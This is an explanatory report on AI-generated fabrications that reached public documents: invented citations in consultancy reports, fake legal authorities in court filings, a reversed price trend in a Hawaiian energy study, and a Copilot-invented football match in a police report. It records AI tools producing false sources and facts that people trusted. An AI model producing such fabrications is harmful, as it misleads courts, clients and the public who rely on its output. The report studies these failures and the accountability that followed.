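In July 2026, GPTZero criticised four reports that PwC Middle East had published since 2024 on AI agents, government services, new vehicle technology and the cybersecurity of electric-car charging. Four citations in total met GPTZero's definition of a hallucination. One was an article on electric vehicles and air quality in Riyadh, listed with three authors and page numbers, that does not appear in the journal PwC named. PwC had far fewer invented references than EY, but it made a more serious claim about its own business.

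In *Transforming Governance* (2025), PwC promoted a system called Citizen Pulse, which was supposed to measure public opinion using data such as traffic patterns and visits to government websites. PwC wrote that public bodies in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia were using it. The Danish and Australian citations led to those countries' public service portals, and the Saudi one to the site of a national reform programme. None of these sites mentioned Citizen Pulse. For the United States, PwC cited a 2022 press release from Qualtrics, a survey software company, which mentioned neither the system nor the two agencies that supposedly used it.

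In its headline, GPTZero accuses PwC of hallucinating both the product and the customers. The accusation about the product is the weaker of the two. PwC's *Citizen Pulse* page offers the report for download and lists a partner and a manager to contact, so the firm was at least marketing something under that name. GPTZero itself found signs that PwC Australia had run Citizen Pulse surveys between 2018 and 2023, though they did not appear to be connected to the system in the report. GPTZero's search for customers covered only public information, so it could have missed an unannounced contract.

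The other three reports mostly cited real sources that did not support the text. PwC credited China with 13 million public charging points, but the International Energy Agency report it cited gave 3.58 million. GPTZero suspects that the larger number was a count of electric cars. PwC also cited a web page on American packaging laws to support a point about batteries. For a result from its own survey of chief executives, it cited a news article that did not mention the survey. An employee would presumably have cited the survey itself, so it looks like software added this reference afterwards.

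One web address in the charging report contained "utm_source=chatgpt.com", a tag that ChatGPT adds to links so that websites can see where visitors came from. The tag shows that somebody copied the link from ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT wrote the report or that the linked source was wrong. It is still better evidence of AI use than GPTZero's estimate that *Transforming Governance* had an 84% chance of being entirely AI-generated, because anyone can inspect the link without a detector. The reports also contained faults that GPTZero attributes to people, including a duplicated paragraph and a missing reference.

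### Accenture's agriculture paper

In 2025, Accenture's African business and Spain's IE University published a policy paper on AI in African farming. GPTZero flagged 15 of its 89 citations in November 2026. Sina's *埃森哲被指发布充斥AI幻觉论文，曾裁员不会用AI员工* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times story, says the 15 included wrong titles and authors' names. Some of them therefore probably refer to real works, and at most 15 could be invented. The paper also contained case studies that did not appear to exist.

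The newspaper examined some of the claims itself, including one in Accenture's paper that AI had detected cocoa swollen shoot disease in Colombia and Ecuador with 99.1% accuracy. GPTZero found that the cited study was about cocoa in Africa. Accenture blamed human error and promised a corrected version. This example doesn't establish whether AI caused the error, since a hurried researcher could also cite an African study for a Latin American claim.

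Some coverage gave a total of 31 false citations. Despite its headline, Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) explains that the total covers three papers. Sixteen of the citations came from two research papers that Accenture employees had posted online, which were not official company publications. The article also warns that GPTZero's definition of a false citation includes real works cited with incorrect details, so nobody has shown that all 31 cited studies are made up.

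The counts for the four firms are a poor basis for ranking them. KPMG's endnotes were short and lacked web addresses, so they were hard to match to any source. EY gave addresses, which made its failures easier to demonstrate. Many of PwC's citations linked to home pages that exist but provide very little evidence.

### How the claims spread

EY had already picked up the McKinsey reference from a blog. The *Canberra Times* then mentioned EY's report in an article that appeared in more than 60 Australian newspapers, though the article may not have included the US$200 billion figure. Each such step makes a false claim harder to detect. Someone who checks a newspaper's citation of EY will find that EY's report exists and contains the claim. Only a reader who also looks up EY's own source will discover that the claim is unsupported.

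KPMG's report said that 55% of chief executives ranked AI as their top investment priority, and attributed the figure to KPMG's own research. Some press coverage of the report repeated it. In its survey of chief executives, published the same month, KPMG gave 71% for what seems to be the same question. GPTZero accepts that there may be an innocent explanation, such as a different survey, but KPMG's attribution was too vague for journalists to tell.

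Chatbots can also spread the reports' claims. Many now search the web before answering and summarise the pages they find. Search systems tend to rank big consultancies' websites highly, and a one-sentence summary usually leaves out the footnotes that might have made a reader suspicious. When GPTZero asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity about the average time to detect loyalty fraud, all three drew on EY's report. GPTZero also published screenshots of chatbots repeating claims from the KPMG and PwC reports. Because GPTZero chose the questions, the screenshots don't show how often ordinary users encounter these claims.

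There is also evidence from outside GPTZero. Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems accepted an invented disease as real. The experiment was meant to deceive them and the consultancies presumably did not mean to mislead anyone, but a search tool cannot easily distinguish deliberate falsehoods from accidental ones. Tian calls the results "second-hand hallucinations". Withdrawing a report does not correct the articles that quoted it, and it makes the original harder for readers of those articles to inspect.

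Some reports about the errors also contain errors. Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* gives EY's US$200 billion figure as US$200 million. The OECD's incident database entry, *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026), states as fact that AI generated KPMG's false citations and case studies, although GPTZero had only inferred this. The entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated.

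### GPTZero's interest and the newspaper's checks

All four investigations came from GPTZero, a company that sells a citation checker. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We don't want to be a policeman of the Internet*, describes it as a $30 million business. Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations* reports that news of the EY investigation arrived in a communications firm's release, whose subject line called the report "72% AI-generated". That figure came from GPTZero's text detector and is separate from the count of false references.

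The Financial Times had no such product to sell. Constantin (2026) writes in *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* that the newspaper verified the errors GPTZero had found in PwC's reports. It also verified the KPMG findings and obtained the denials from the organisations concerned, and those denials do not depend on anyone's software. These checks make it hard to dismiss the main examples as marketing. They give less support to GPTZero's totals, because a journalist can confirm that a claim is false without agreeing on how to classify all 45 citations. A denial from UBS also cannot show whether a chatbot or an employee invented the claim.

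GPTZero's commercial interest probably matters most in which reports it chooses to write about. It scans consultancies' publications automatically and writes about them one at a time. GPTZero does not say in its accounts of EY, KPMG and PwC how many other reports it scanned and found sound, so readers cannot tell from them what share of the industry's reports contain invented sources.

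## Who answers when lawyers file invented authorities?

The false references in the consultancies' reports were found because an academic, a reporter or a software company happened to look for them. In a lawsuit, the other side pays somebody to look. Each party cites "authorities", the judgments and statutes that support its argument, and its opponent gains if one of them doesn't exist. A judge can order the lawyer, who has signed the document by name, to produce the missing case and explain it under oath, and the judge usually rules in public. Court filings therefore provide the best record of fabricated outputs and of what people do after they are caught.

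### Mata v. Avianca

In the first case to attract wide attention, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca argued that the claim came too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability. In March 2023, Mata's lawyers responded with a filing that cited at least six judgments ChatGPT had invented.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, Steven Schwartz researched and wrote the filing that cited invented cases. He could not practise in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed it under penalty of perjury. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that LoDuca had read it for style and grammar without opening any of the cited cases. LoDuca had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted his research.

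Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca passed their reply to Schwartz unread. When Castel ordered copies of the judgments, LoDuca won extra time by falsely claiming to be on vacation, then filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also made up. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, began with a man's wrongful death, switched to a different passenger the airline had not let board, and stopped without a conclusion. Schwartz had looked for the full judgment, failed to find it and kept quiet. He testified that he "just never thought it could be made up".

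The lawyers began to tell the truth in late May, ten weeks after Avianca's reply. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. They also had to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion, according to Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. Castel wrote that the record would look quite different if they had come clean in March or April. The bad faith he punished lay largely in what they did after the challenge, so the decision is little guide to how courts should penalize an honest lawyer for one unchecked citation.

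### What the signature promises

Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he held the lawyers to a duty that predates such tools. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes Castel as saying that a fake opinion is not "existing law".

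The lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it even if someone else did the research. In October 2025, a New York lawyer, Howard Benjamin, told a judge that another attorney had prepared a motion containing invented cases. Benjamin denied ever having used AI in his practice but conceded that he should have checked the motion, according to Law360's *NY Atty Blames Another Lawyer For AI-Faked Case Citations* (2025). Nissenbaum's problem of "many hands" is much smaller here than in a consultancy, because the court knows whom to question before anyone has established who made the mistake.

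Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, lawyers should understand the risks of generative AI, verify its output and supervise how others use it (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*). Rule 11 makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional.

### Sullivan & Cromwell's apology

Schwartz and LoDuca worked for a small firm with a limited research subscription. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious firms on Wall Street, had no such excuse. On 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings that misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code and contained several inaccurate case citations, according to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. Lawyers at an opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner,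 spotted the errors.

On 18 April Andrew Dietderich, co-head of Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, wrote to Chief Judge Martin Glenn to apologise. Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) reports that the letter attributed errors to AI hallucinations. *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype* (Mukunda, 2026) adds that Dietderich told the judge the firm had comprehensive AI policies and training, that staff had not followed them, and that a second review had missed the problem.

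The firm admitted the cause within nine days of filing, which was far better conduct than that of Mata's lawyers. But its policies are a weak defence because they prove the firm knew about the risk, so it could not plead ignorance as Schwartz had.

An AI policy can evidently help a law firm avoid a sanction without keeping false law out of its briefs. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, which Delaware's Court of Chancery decided on 13 November 2026, a lawyer had filed a brief that cited real cases but included quotations that did not appear in them. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer, when told of the problem, submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions in place. The firm had trained over 200 staff and adopted an AI policy, and this lawyer chaired its AI subcommittee. The court imposed no penalty on the firm but made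 the lawyer personally pay $2,500.

### Errors from a legal research tool

Westlaw is a subscription database of judgments and statutes, and American lawyers have long used it to check that a case exists and is still good law. Its publisher now sells AI tools that draw on the database. Like the academic search tools that Tay tested, these probably invent fewer sources than a plain chatbot does.

AI research tools can still misdescribe what they find. On 2 October 2026, a federal court in New York ruled on filings in *Mercante v. Tarzia*, which the docket service PacerMonitor lists as a suit for assault, libel and slander before Judge Margo Brodie. According to *Commit or Abstain?*, the person who wrote the filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Confirming a proposition, the statement of law for which a lawyer cites a case, requires checking that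 the case supports it.

The same paper cites a 2025 evaluation in which commercial legal research tools, some of them marketed as free of hallucinations, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. In a separate 2024 study, general-purpose models did so on at least 58%. Vendors have since updated the products tested, so these percentages may no longer hold, but the ruling suggests that the problem persists.

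Lawyers can also misunderstand what their tools do. State Farm's outside lawyers admitted that eight court filings for the insurer cited non-existent authorities. Brinsa writes in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* that the lawyer responsible wrongly believed the AI platform was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself. A lawyer who thinks the software has already checked that an authority exists has little reason to check again.

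A lawyer can cite an invented authority without deliberately opening an AI tool. In England, Ravinder Dhillon, a senior prosecutor, cited a precedent that did not exist to the High Court, and two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian, quoted in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), understood that the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search.

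### Sanctions and the blameless client

Courts can impose a wide range of penalties. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge removed a California attorney from a Massachusetts insurance dispute for relying on fictitious cases and holdings in three filings. The judge also ordered payment of up to $10,000 towards the other side's costs. Appellate courts have also referred lawyers to the bar, which can suspend or disbar them. *ai sanction cases archive* (2025) records that a court in Mississippi fined a plaintiff's former lawyer $4,000, required the lawyer to take a course on AI-generated citations, and fined the plaintiff $1,000.

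A client can lose much more than that. In 2024 the toy company Flycatcher sued several businesses, alleging that thieves had stolen its toys from trucks and that online shops were selling them at suspiciously low prices. It did not accuse the defendants of the theft. One of them, Affable Avenue, hired Steven Feldman, who practised alone. Feldman's motion to dismiss, filed in June 2025, contained many false citations.

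Judge Katherine Polk Failla asked why she should not strike the filing. Feldman blamed "sophisticated AI hallucination mechanisms rather than intentional misconduct", Law360 reports. His reply also contained a false quotation, attributing to the *Mata* decision a passage from a 2023 article about the case, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, recounts.

In February 2026, after three episodes of this kind, Failla concluded that Feldman "has not, and apparently cannot, learn from his mistakes". According to Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026), she said she had to enter default judgment against Affable Avenue. Because of its lawyer's citations, the company lost its case without a trial of its defence.

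Ending the case seems hard on the client, but if a court lets it continue, the opponent keeps paying lawyers to hunt for cases that do not exist. A fine does not reimburse the opponent, though an order for costs can. American courts generally hold clients to what their lawyers do and leave them to sue for malpractice, where they can recover only as much as the lawyer or an insurer can pay. Even a client whose case survives may suffer because, as Castel pointed out, the invented precedents may have replaced arguments based on real ones.

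### Rules that spell out the duty to verify

*Commit or Abstain?* describes proposals in California and Texas to write the duty to check citations into their rules. The State Bar of California would amend its rule on honesty towards courts to require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Public comment closed on 6 August 2026, and the bar had not adopted the change when the paper appeared in October. In June, the Supreme Court of Texas gave preliminary approval to a rule under which anyone who signs a filing represents that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that a third state, apparently Florida judging by the docket number, has changed its court rules to require verification that authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

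The wording matters because many of the recorded errors involve real cases. The Texas rule mentions holdings, the points of law that courts decide, so it covers a real judgment cited for a ruling it never made. A lawyer could still argue that a careless misreading is not a fabrication. California's word "accurate" might cover the same error or only the details of the citation.

Other courts have targeted the technology itself. Cheong and colleagues count more than 100 orders from American judges, some banning AI-generated filings and others requiring lawyers to disclose that they used AI. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks these orders, describes a New York court that will strike out an AI-assisted filing unless its author certifies that it was independently checked for accuracy. One defence lawyer told Cheong and colleagues that disclosure orders were "vague and unenforceable" because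 nobody could agree whether a spelling corrector counts as generative AI. A duty to verify every citation avoids that dispute because it applies however the lawyer found the case.

Rule 11 arguably already required all of this. An explicit rule mainly removes the excuse that skimming the brief or trusting a colleague counted as a reasonable inquiry.

### How many cases are there?

The most widely used count is a database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began in April 2025 after noticing how little data existed on hallucinations in legal work. It held 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), up from the 2,203 that *Commit or Abstain?* found on 19 October. In 933 of those 2,203, a party had cited a real authority for something that authority did not support.

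Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and labels information from rulings. To include a case, he requires that the court found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated material, though he makes occasional exceptions where nobody confirmed the use of AI. An opponent's accusation is not enough, and the database leaves out false citations that no court has discussed.

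These criteria make individual entries fairly reliable, but the database cannot produce an error rate because it does not contain the number of filings prepared with AI. Its count of errors is also incomplete. Eugene Volokh, a legal scholar, called the reported decisions the tip of the iceberg in a post republished as Libertarian Guide's *AI Hallucination Case Stemming from Use of a Paralegal’s AI-Based Research*. Judges do not mention every false citation, and most rulings by state trial courts never reach Westlaw. The United States accounted for 1,492 of 2,184 cases on 12 October, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal software company, but this does not show that American lawyers are unusually careless. Charlotin told Robert that American court records are easier to search.

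Cheong and colleagues report that most of the 1,345 incidents in the database in April 2026 involved people representing themselves (803), while 509 involved attorneys and 16 involved judges. A smaller British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), has a similar pattern, with 64 of its 100 confirmed or suspected entries categorized as self-represented and 18 as lawyers and their firms. Lee warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors.

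### Have sanctions deterred anyone?

When the *Mata* story broke, the programmer Simon Willison suspected that it would spread widely enough to keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. Willison (2025) later called that assumption naive. The growth of Charlotin's database, which Mukunda notes went from about 90 entries to 1,333 in a year, seems to confirm that it was. But the database was new at the start of that year, so part of the growth came from Charlotin finding older cases, and a cumulative total can only rise.

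New cases per quarter are more informative, and they have fallen in 2026. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Some of this fall may disappear as late entries arrive. Subtracting the later quarters from the November total leaves 1,406 cases dated before April, but the database held only 1,333 cases of any date on 23 April, so Charlotin must have added at least 73 of the earlier cases after that. The fourth-quarter figure in particular is too recent to be reliable.

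If the decline is real, it happened even though lawyers are using AI more. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms over the summer, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. They are a small, young part of the profession, but a fall in recorded errors while use rose would suggest that each use has become less risky.

Fear of sanctions is only one possible reason. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. Liu and colleagues make that explanation less certain, because they found no consistent decline in citation hallucinations across eight generations of ChatGPT models. However, they did not test every product lawyers use. Judges may also have stopped writing about an error that no longer surprises them. People without lawyers, who have no licence to lose and may never have heard of *Mata*, make up most of the cases, so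 the total could fall even if lawyers' behaviour had not changed.

The experts who count these cases disagree about how serious the problem remains. Charlotin, who has also developed an automated reference checker, nonetheless told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". Lee expected in early 2025 that better technology would soon solve the problem, but now writes that it is still significant.

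Sanctions clearly fail to deter some of the lawyers who have most reason to fear them because they know a court is scrutinizing their filings. Feldman filed false material while explaining earlier false material to a judge. In June 2026, lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, replaced a brief that cited fake cases with one that contained more of them, as Masnick recounts in *ai hallucinations*.

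A penalty can make a lawyer more careful only if the lawyer suspects something needs checking. Schwartz thought ChatGPT had found its cases somewhere, and State Farm's lawyer thought the software had verified the cases. Trying to open each case before filing would have corrected both beliefs, which a larger fine would not have done.

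## What happens when the false output is a figure or a fact?

A lawyer can test a citation by trying to open the case at the location it gives. To check an uncited number, someone has to work out which record would contain the true figure, find that record and make sure the two figures measure the same thing.

Failing to find a number is also weaker evidence of fabrication than failing to find an article. A journal's archive is complete, so an article missing from it almost certainly does not exist. A figure might come from a private database, an unpublished survey or the writer's own arithmetic. If the imaginary bus report lists 112 routes for a county and the county's files list 109, the consultancy can reply that it counted on a different date. A bare number also comes with no named specialist who could disown it.

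Well-documented examples from ordinary business reports are scarce, probably because few people outside the firm and its client ever see the reports. *Your AI reporting tool is making up your client's numbers* (2026), an unsigned article by Web Project Studios, which sells support for AI workflows, describes one case. An agency used an AI tool to write a client's monthly advertising report. The client's search adverts had a click-through rate of 1.9%, or about one click for every 50 views. To explain the weak result, the report cited an industry average of 4.2%, without a source or a date, and the account manager sent it. Web Project Studios could not find the figure anywhere and concluded that the tool had invented it.

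This story comes from one firm, which doesn't name the agency and profits if readers worry about such errors. Its conclusion is also a little too strong, since an average from a private database would be just as hard to find. The client was less able to tell whether the number was real, and the number made its adverts look less than half as effective as its competitors'. The same article describes AI tools that list clicks from one period under another. Those numbers are real, so finding them somewhere in the client's data would not reveal the mistake.

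### A price trend in reverse

The University of Hawaiʻi Economic Research Organization (UHERO) publishes studies of the state's economy. On 29 June 2026 it posted a report on Oʻahu's electricity by Michael Roberts, an economics professor, and Ethan Hartley, a doctoral student. They concluded that the island needed no new power plants burning gas or any other fuel, and that large solar farms would be cheaper. The report had powerful critics from the start, because Governor Josh Green supports a gas plant proposed by the Japanese company JERA, and the utility Hawaiian Electric wants to upgrade one of its own plants.

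The first error to be found does not seem to have involved AI. Roberts and Hartley put the price of power from big solar farms at 8 to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. That was the price in 2018, according to Civil Beat (2026), a Hawaiʻi news site, and it has since risen to between 21 and 23 cents. Hawaiian Electric pointed out the error. Roberts thanked the company, published a correction and said the overall findings still stood.

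Roberts made a worse mistake in the correction. He wrote that contract prices for solar farms with batteries on the US mainland had been "flat to falling" between 2018 and 2024, but they had doubled. He explained in Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *UHERO fellow admits error in energy report came from AI* (2026) that an AI assistant had wrongly summarised a study by Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory. The summary "looked right to me," he said, and he used it without checking it.

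The study was real and dealt with the right subject, but the assistant got the direction of the trend wrong. Civil Beat calls this "AI-hallucinated data", which wrongly suggests that the assistant made up a set of prices. Checking that the study existed would not have caught the error, but anyone who opened the study to look for the trend should have seen it.

The direction of mainland prices mattered because Roberts and Hartley blamed much of the rise in Hawaiʻi's solar prices on "soft costs", such as the expense of getting permits, which the state could reduce through reform. If mainland prices had stayed flat, the increase in Hawaiʻi would need a local explanation. Since mainland prices doubled too, part of the increase may come from causes that no reform in Hawaiʻi can remove.

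The report's totals were sensitive to these prices. The Hawaii State Energy Office's *Review of the Hartley/Roberts Report, Hawaiʻi's Electricity Future* (2026) quotes the report's own tests, in which building and running the electricity system from 2027 to 2050 would cost about $24.7 billion under baseline assumptions, $28.0 billion if solar and batteries cost 50% more, and $28.8 billion if they cost 70% more. These figures do not show that gas would be cheaper, because that depends on what the gas plans would cost under the same assumptions. The energy office is also part of the administration of a governor who backs the gas plant. Many of its objections have nothing to do with AI, such as the one to the report's assumption that solar farms could cover 31,500 acres of Oʻahu.

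Roberts withdrew the report on 7 July, eight days after publication. By then he had audited the rest of it and found further errors, including one that inflated the cost of JERA's project. He said publicly that some of the mistakes had made the case against gas look stronger than the corrected data would support. He also said he had relied on an AI assistant and had not checked its work. Deloitte took until September to give the Australian government a comparable account.

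The University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa disclosed less than the author did. Its notice, *Faculty author temporarily withdraws UHERO report on Hawaiʻi's electricity future* (2026), mentioned "identified errors" without describing them and did not mention AI. It did stress that the findings in any UHERO publication belong to the authors. UHERO's director, Carl Bonham, later promised to label independent work more clearly, which would tell readers whose conclusions they are reading but would not have caught a reversed trend.

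Bonham was more candid with Hawaiʻi Public Radio. Reports by UHERO's fellows do not always go through peer review, and he said the organisation had tended to rely on academics' own care. For much of what it publishes, he said, "that's not enough". He wants better vetting, but not so much that it stops UHERO from publishing.

Roberts said he had answered Hawaiian Electric too quickly. Corrections are risky because the writer is under pressure and reviewers may assume that a short amendment needs less scrutiny than the original. Deloitte's corrected Australian report also needed another correction. Roberts and Hartley have reclassified their own report as a working paper and invited their critics to comment on the next draft. Roberts still expects solar to come out cheapest, and the errors described so far do not show whether he is right.

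### A football match that never took place

In Britain, a false fact from an AI search became part of a national scandal. The Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv was due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. Birmingham City Council had to set the terms for the match, and it took advice from a Safety Advisory Group made up of the police, the council and others. West Midlands Police recommended barring the visiting fans. On 16 October the group agreed, and the decision drew heavy public criticism.

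The group then arranged to reconsider the matter on 24 October and asked the force for a written report on its intelligence. The police wrote that Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. That match never took place. One person at the force told inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

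Much of the report concerned disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, checked the report against Dutch records and interviews with Dutch commanders. The table gives five of the inaccuracies that Cooke (2026) lists in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*.

| What West Midlands Police wrote | What Cooke found |
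|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan went into a canal, apparently thrown by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official Dutch reports recorded one assault on one driver |
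| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The invented match was the easiest of these to disprove. A match has two named teams, a competition and a date, and clubs publish their results, so anyone in the group could have looked it up, much as they would a citation. The figure of 5,000 officers was harder to check because somebody had to ask the Dutch police.

The origin of that figure is also unclear. The force's records of a video meeting with Dutch commanders put the deployment at about 2,000. The commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers, but when discussing a match in Paris involving Israel's national team. Craig Guildford, the chief constable, later called the number a "professional assumption". A person may have applied a real figure from one city to another, and its presence in the same document as a Copilot error does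 not prove that Copilot produced it.

Nobody can now establish what the Dutch commanders said. Neither force recorded the meeting, and the West Midlands officer who attended turned his handwritten notes into an email and then disposed of them. Cooke also found that some of the material in the written report had not gone through the force's intelligence unit, whose commander did not help prepare the report. The force had therefore not validated everything it relied on.

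### Did the AI errors cause the ban?

The West Ham match cannot have caused the original decision, because the group decided eight days before it received the report that mentioned the match. Cooke reviewed recordings of the two oral briefings given before the decision. He found the first broadly accurate, and the second did not repeat the false claims.

Other material from an AI search did arrive in time. On 9 October the group's chair asked the police to explain their reasons more clearly, and the commander in charge replied by letter the next day. He wrote that people had gone into the river and that the disorder had targeted Muslim communities. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of Parliament, some of the questionable information in that letter came from an AI search. The committee did not specify which claims came from the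 search.

Even without AI, the police had reasons to worry, including intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to arm themselves before the match. But in their evidence to the group, they said much less about that danger than about the Israeli fans' behaviour. Cooke attributed the imbalance to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. He found no evidence that antisemitism had motivated the recommendation.

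The committee also blamed the advisory group, which had accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for a justification afterwards. This gave the police a chance to "further harden their evidence", and put them in much the same position as an analyst who asks a chatbot for references to support a finished paragraph.

### Two denials to Parliament

Guildford first answered questions about the invented match on 1 December 2025. He told the committee that it came from "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had found it with AI. On 6 January he returned and said the force had "got to the bottom of" the matter. He said the source was a Google search and that West Midlands Police did not use AI. He had told Cooke's inspectors the same thing about the report.

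He corrected himself in a letter on 12 January, naming Copilot and apologising. He said he had honestly believed his earlier answer, based on advice he had received. The committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it. It had seen evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff had not initially told him about it.

However, others in the force knew about Copilot by the time of the chief's second appearance, and the committee had asked him specifically about AI five weeks earlier. Its members criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". His own staff could have answered the question, and the fact that nobody had mentioned AI to him was not enough to justify a categorical denial that the force used it.

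Cooke sent his findings to the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, on 14 January. She said she no longer had confidence in Guildford, who then announced his immediate retirement, as The Jerusalem Post reports. Guildford instead emphasised that the "political and media frenzy" around his position had become harmful to the force, in a statement quoted by Jacques (2026) in *IOPC will not rule out conduct investigations*. The hallucination was not the only reason he lost his job. The AI error and the false denials made his position much harder to defend, but Cooke had also criticised the force for exaggerating the violence in Amsterdam, keeping poor records and consulting local Jewish representatives too late.

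The investigation into individual conduct has continued since he left. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, announced on 19 January that the force had that day referred a senior officer and a staff member to it over the force's use of AI. On 26 August, the IOPC (2026) said it was investigating Guildford, another senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other officers for possible misconduct.

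The allegations cover several stages of producing the police report. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The senior officer, who led work on the written report, allegedly failed to ensure that it was accurate. Guildford may have had oversight of the report, and the watchdog is examining whether he failed to have it properly scrutinised. The watchdog had reached no finding against any of them by that date, and the notices do not mean that disciplinary proceedings will follow.

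## How do organisations explain themselves when they are caught?

Over six weeks, Craig Guildford gave Parliament three explanations for an invented football match, and only the last mentioned Copilot. Few organisations face that sort of questioning. Most issue a statement of two or three sentences, often within hours of a reporter's call, and the same explanations recur.

| Explanation | Who gave it | What they conceded | What they denied or left open |
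|---|---|---|---|
| The findings are unaffected | Deloitte Australia, August 2025; Deloitte Canada, November 2025 | Some references were wrong | Denied that the errors affected the findings |
| These are formatting errors | The White House, May 2025 | The report needed corrections | Left open whether a person or an AI tool had invented sources |
| Staff have guidelines to follow | KPMG, June 2026; PwC Middle East, mid-2026 | The reports needed removing or updating | Left open whether anybody had broken the guidelines |
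| The work was not for a client | EY Canada, May 2026 | The firm had published the study | Denied any connection to client work |
| A person made the mistake | Accenture, November 2026 | The paper contained errors | Denied having found evidence that AI caused them |
| Every language model does this | Google, October 2025 | Its chatbot had produced false statements | Left open whether Google could have prevented them |
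| Users were warned | Google, October 2025 | It knew of the risk | Left open who had seen the warning |

### Were the findings unaffected?

On 22 August 2025, Deloitte drafted a press statement within about three hours of hearing from its client, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which has since released the draft. It began "We stand by our work and the findings in the report" and added that "the content of each article referenced is accurate". Two of the four works in question were books that did not exist. That evening the firm wrote to the department that the errors "in no way impact or affect the substantive content of the report".

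Deloitte could not have known that yet. It had not yet done the wider review that found further errors, which it reported to the Department of Finance on 2 September, and the newspaper had not yet asked about the false court quotation in the body of the report. Deloitte removed that quotation in the September version but kept the assurance almost word for word. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) quotes the note to readers, which again extended the assurance to the "substantive content" as well as the findings, although the court quotation was surely part of that content.

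The report's findings are easier to defend if the false sources were added after the team had reached them. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that its staff had used MyAssist and ChatGPT on the citations "at the conclusion of the Assurance Review". If so, the invented books cannot have led the team to its recommendations. A draft dated before that step would confirm Deloitte's account if it already contained the recommendations.

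If someone adds a reference after reaching a conclusion, the conclusion has to rest on other evidence. Much of the Australian report probably does. Some footnotes cite interview records and documents that Deloitte kept on file, and the findings about poor documentation and system defects could rest on those and on the code, though outsiders can't check that material. The passages on administrative law relied more on published commentary, so they lost more of their support when the commentary turned out not to exist.

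The client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, changed its view. In her letter of 8 September, which the department released, Tania Rishniw warned that the errors could undermine "the substance and credibility of the analysis and recommendations". By October a department spokesman was telling Tadros and Karp that "the substance of the independent review is retained". The department needed a usable review, so its agreement counts for less than an outside reviewer's would.

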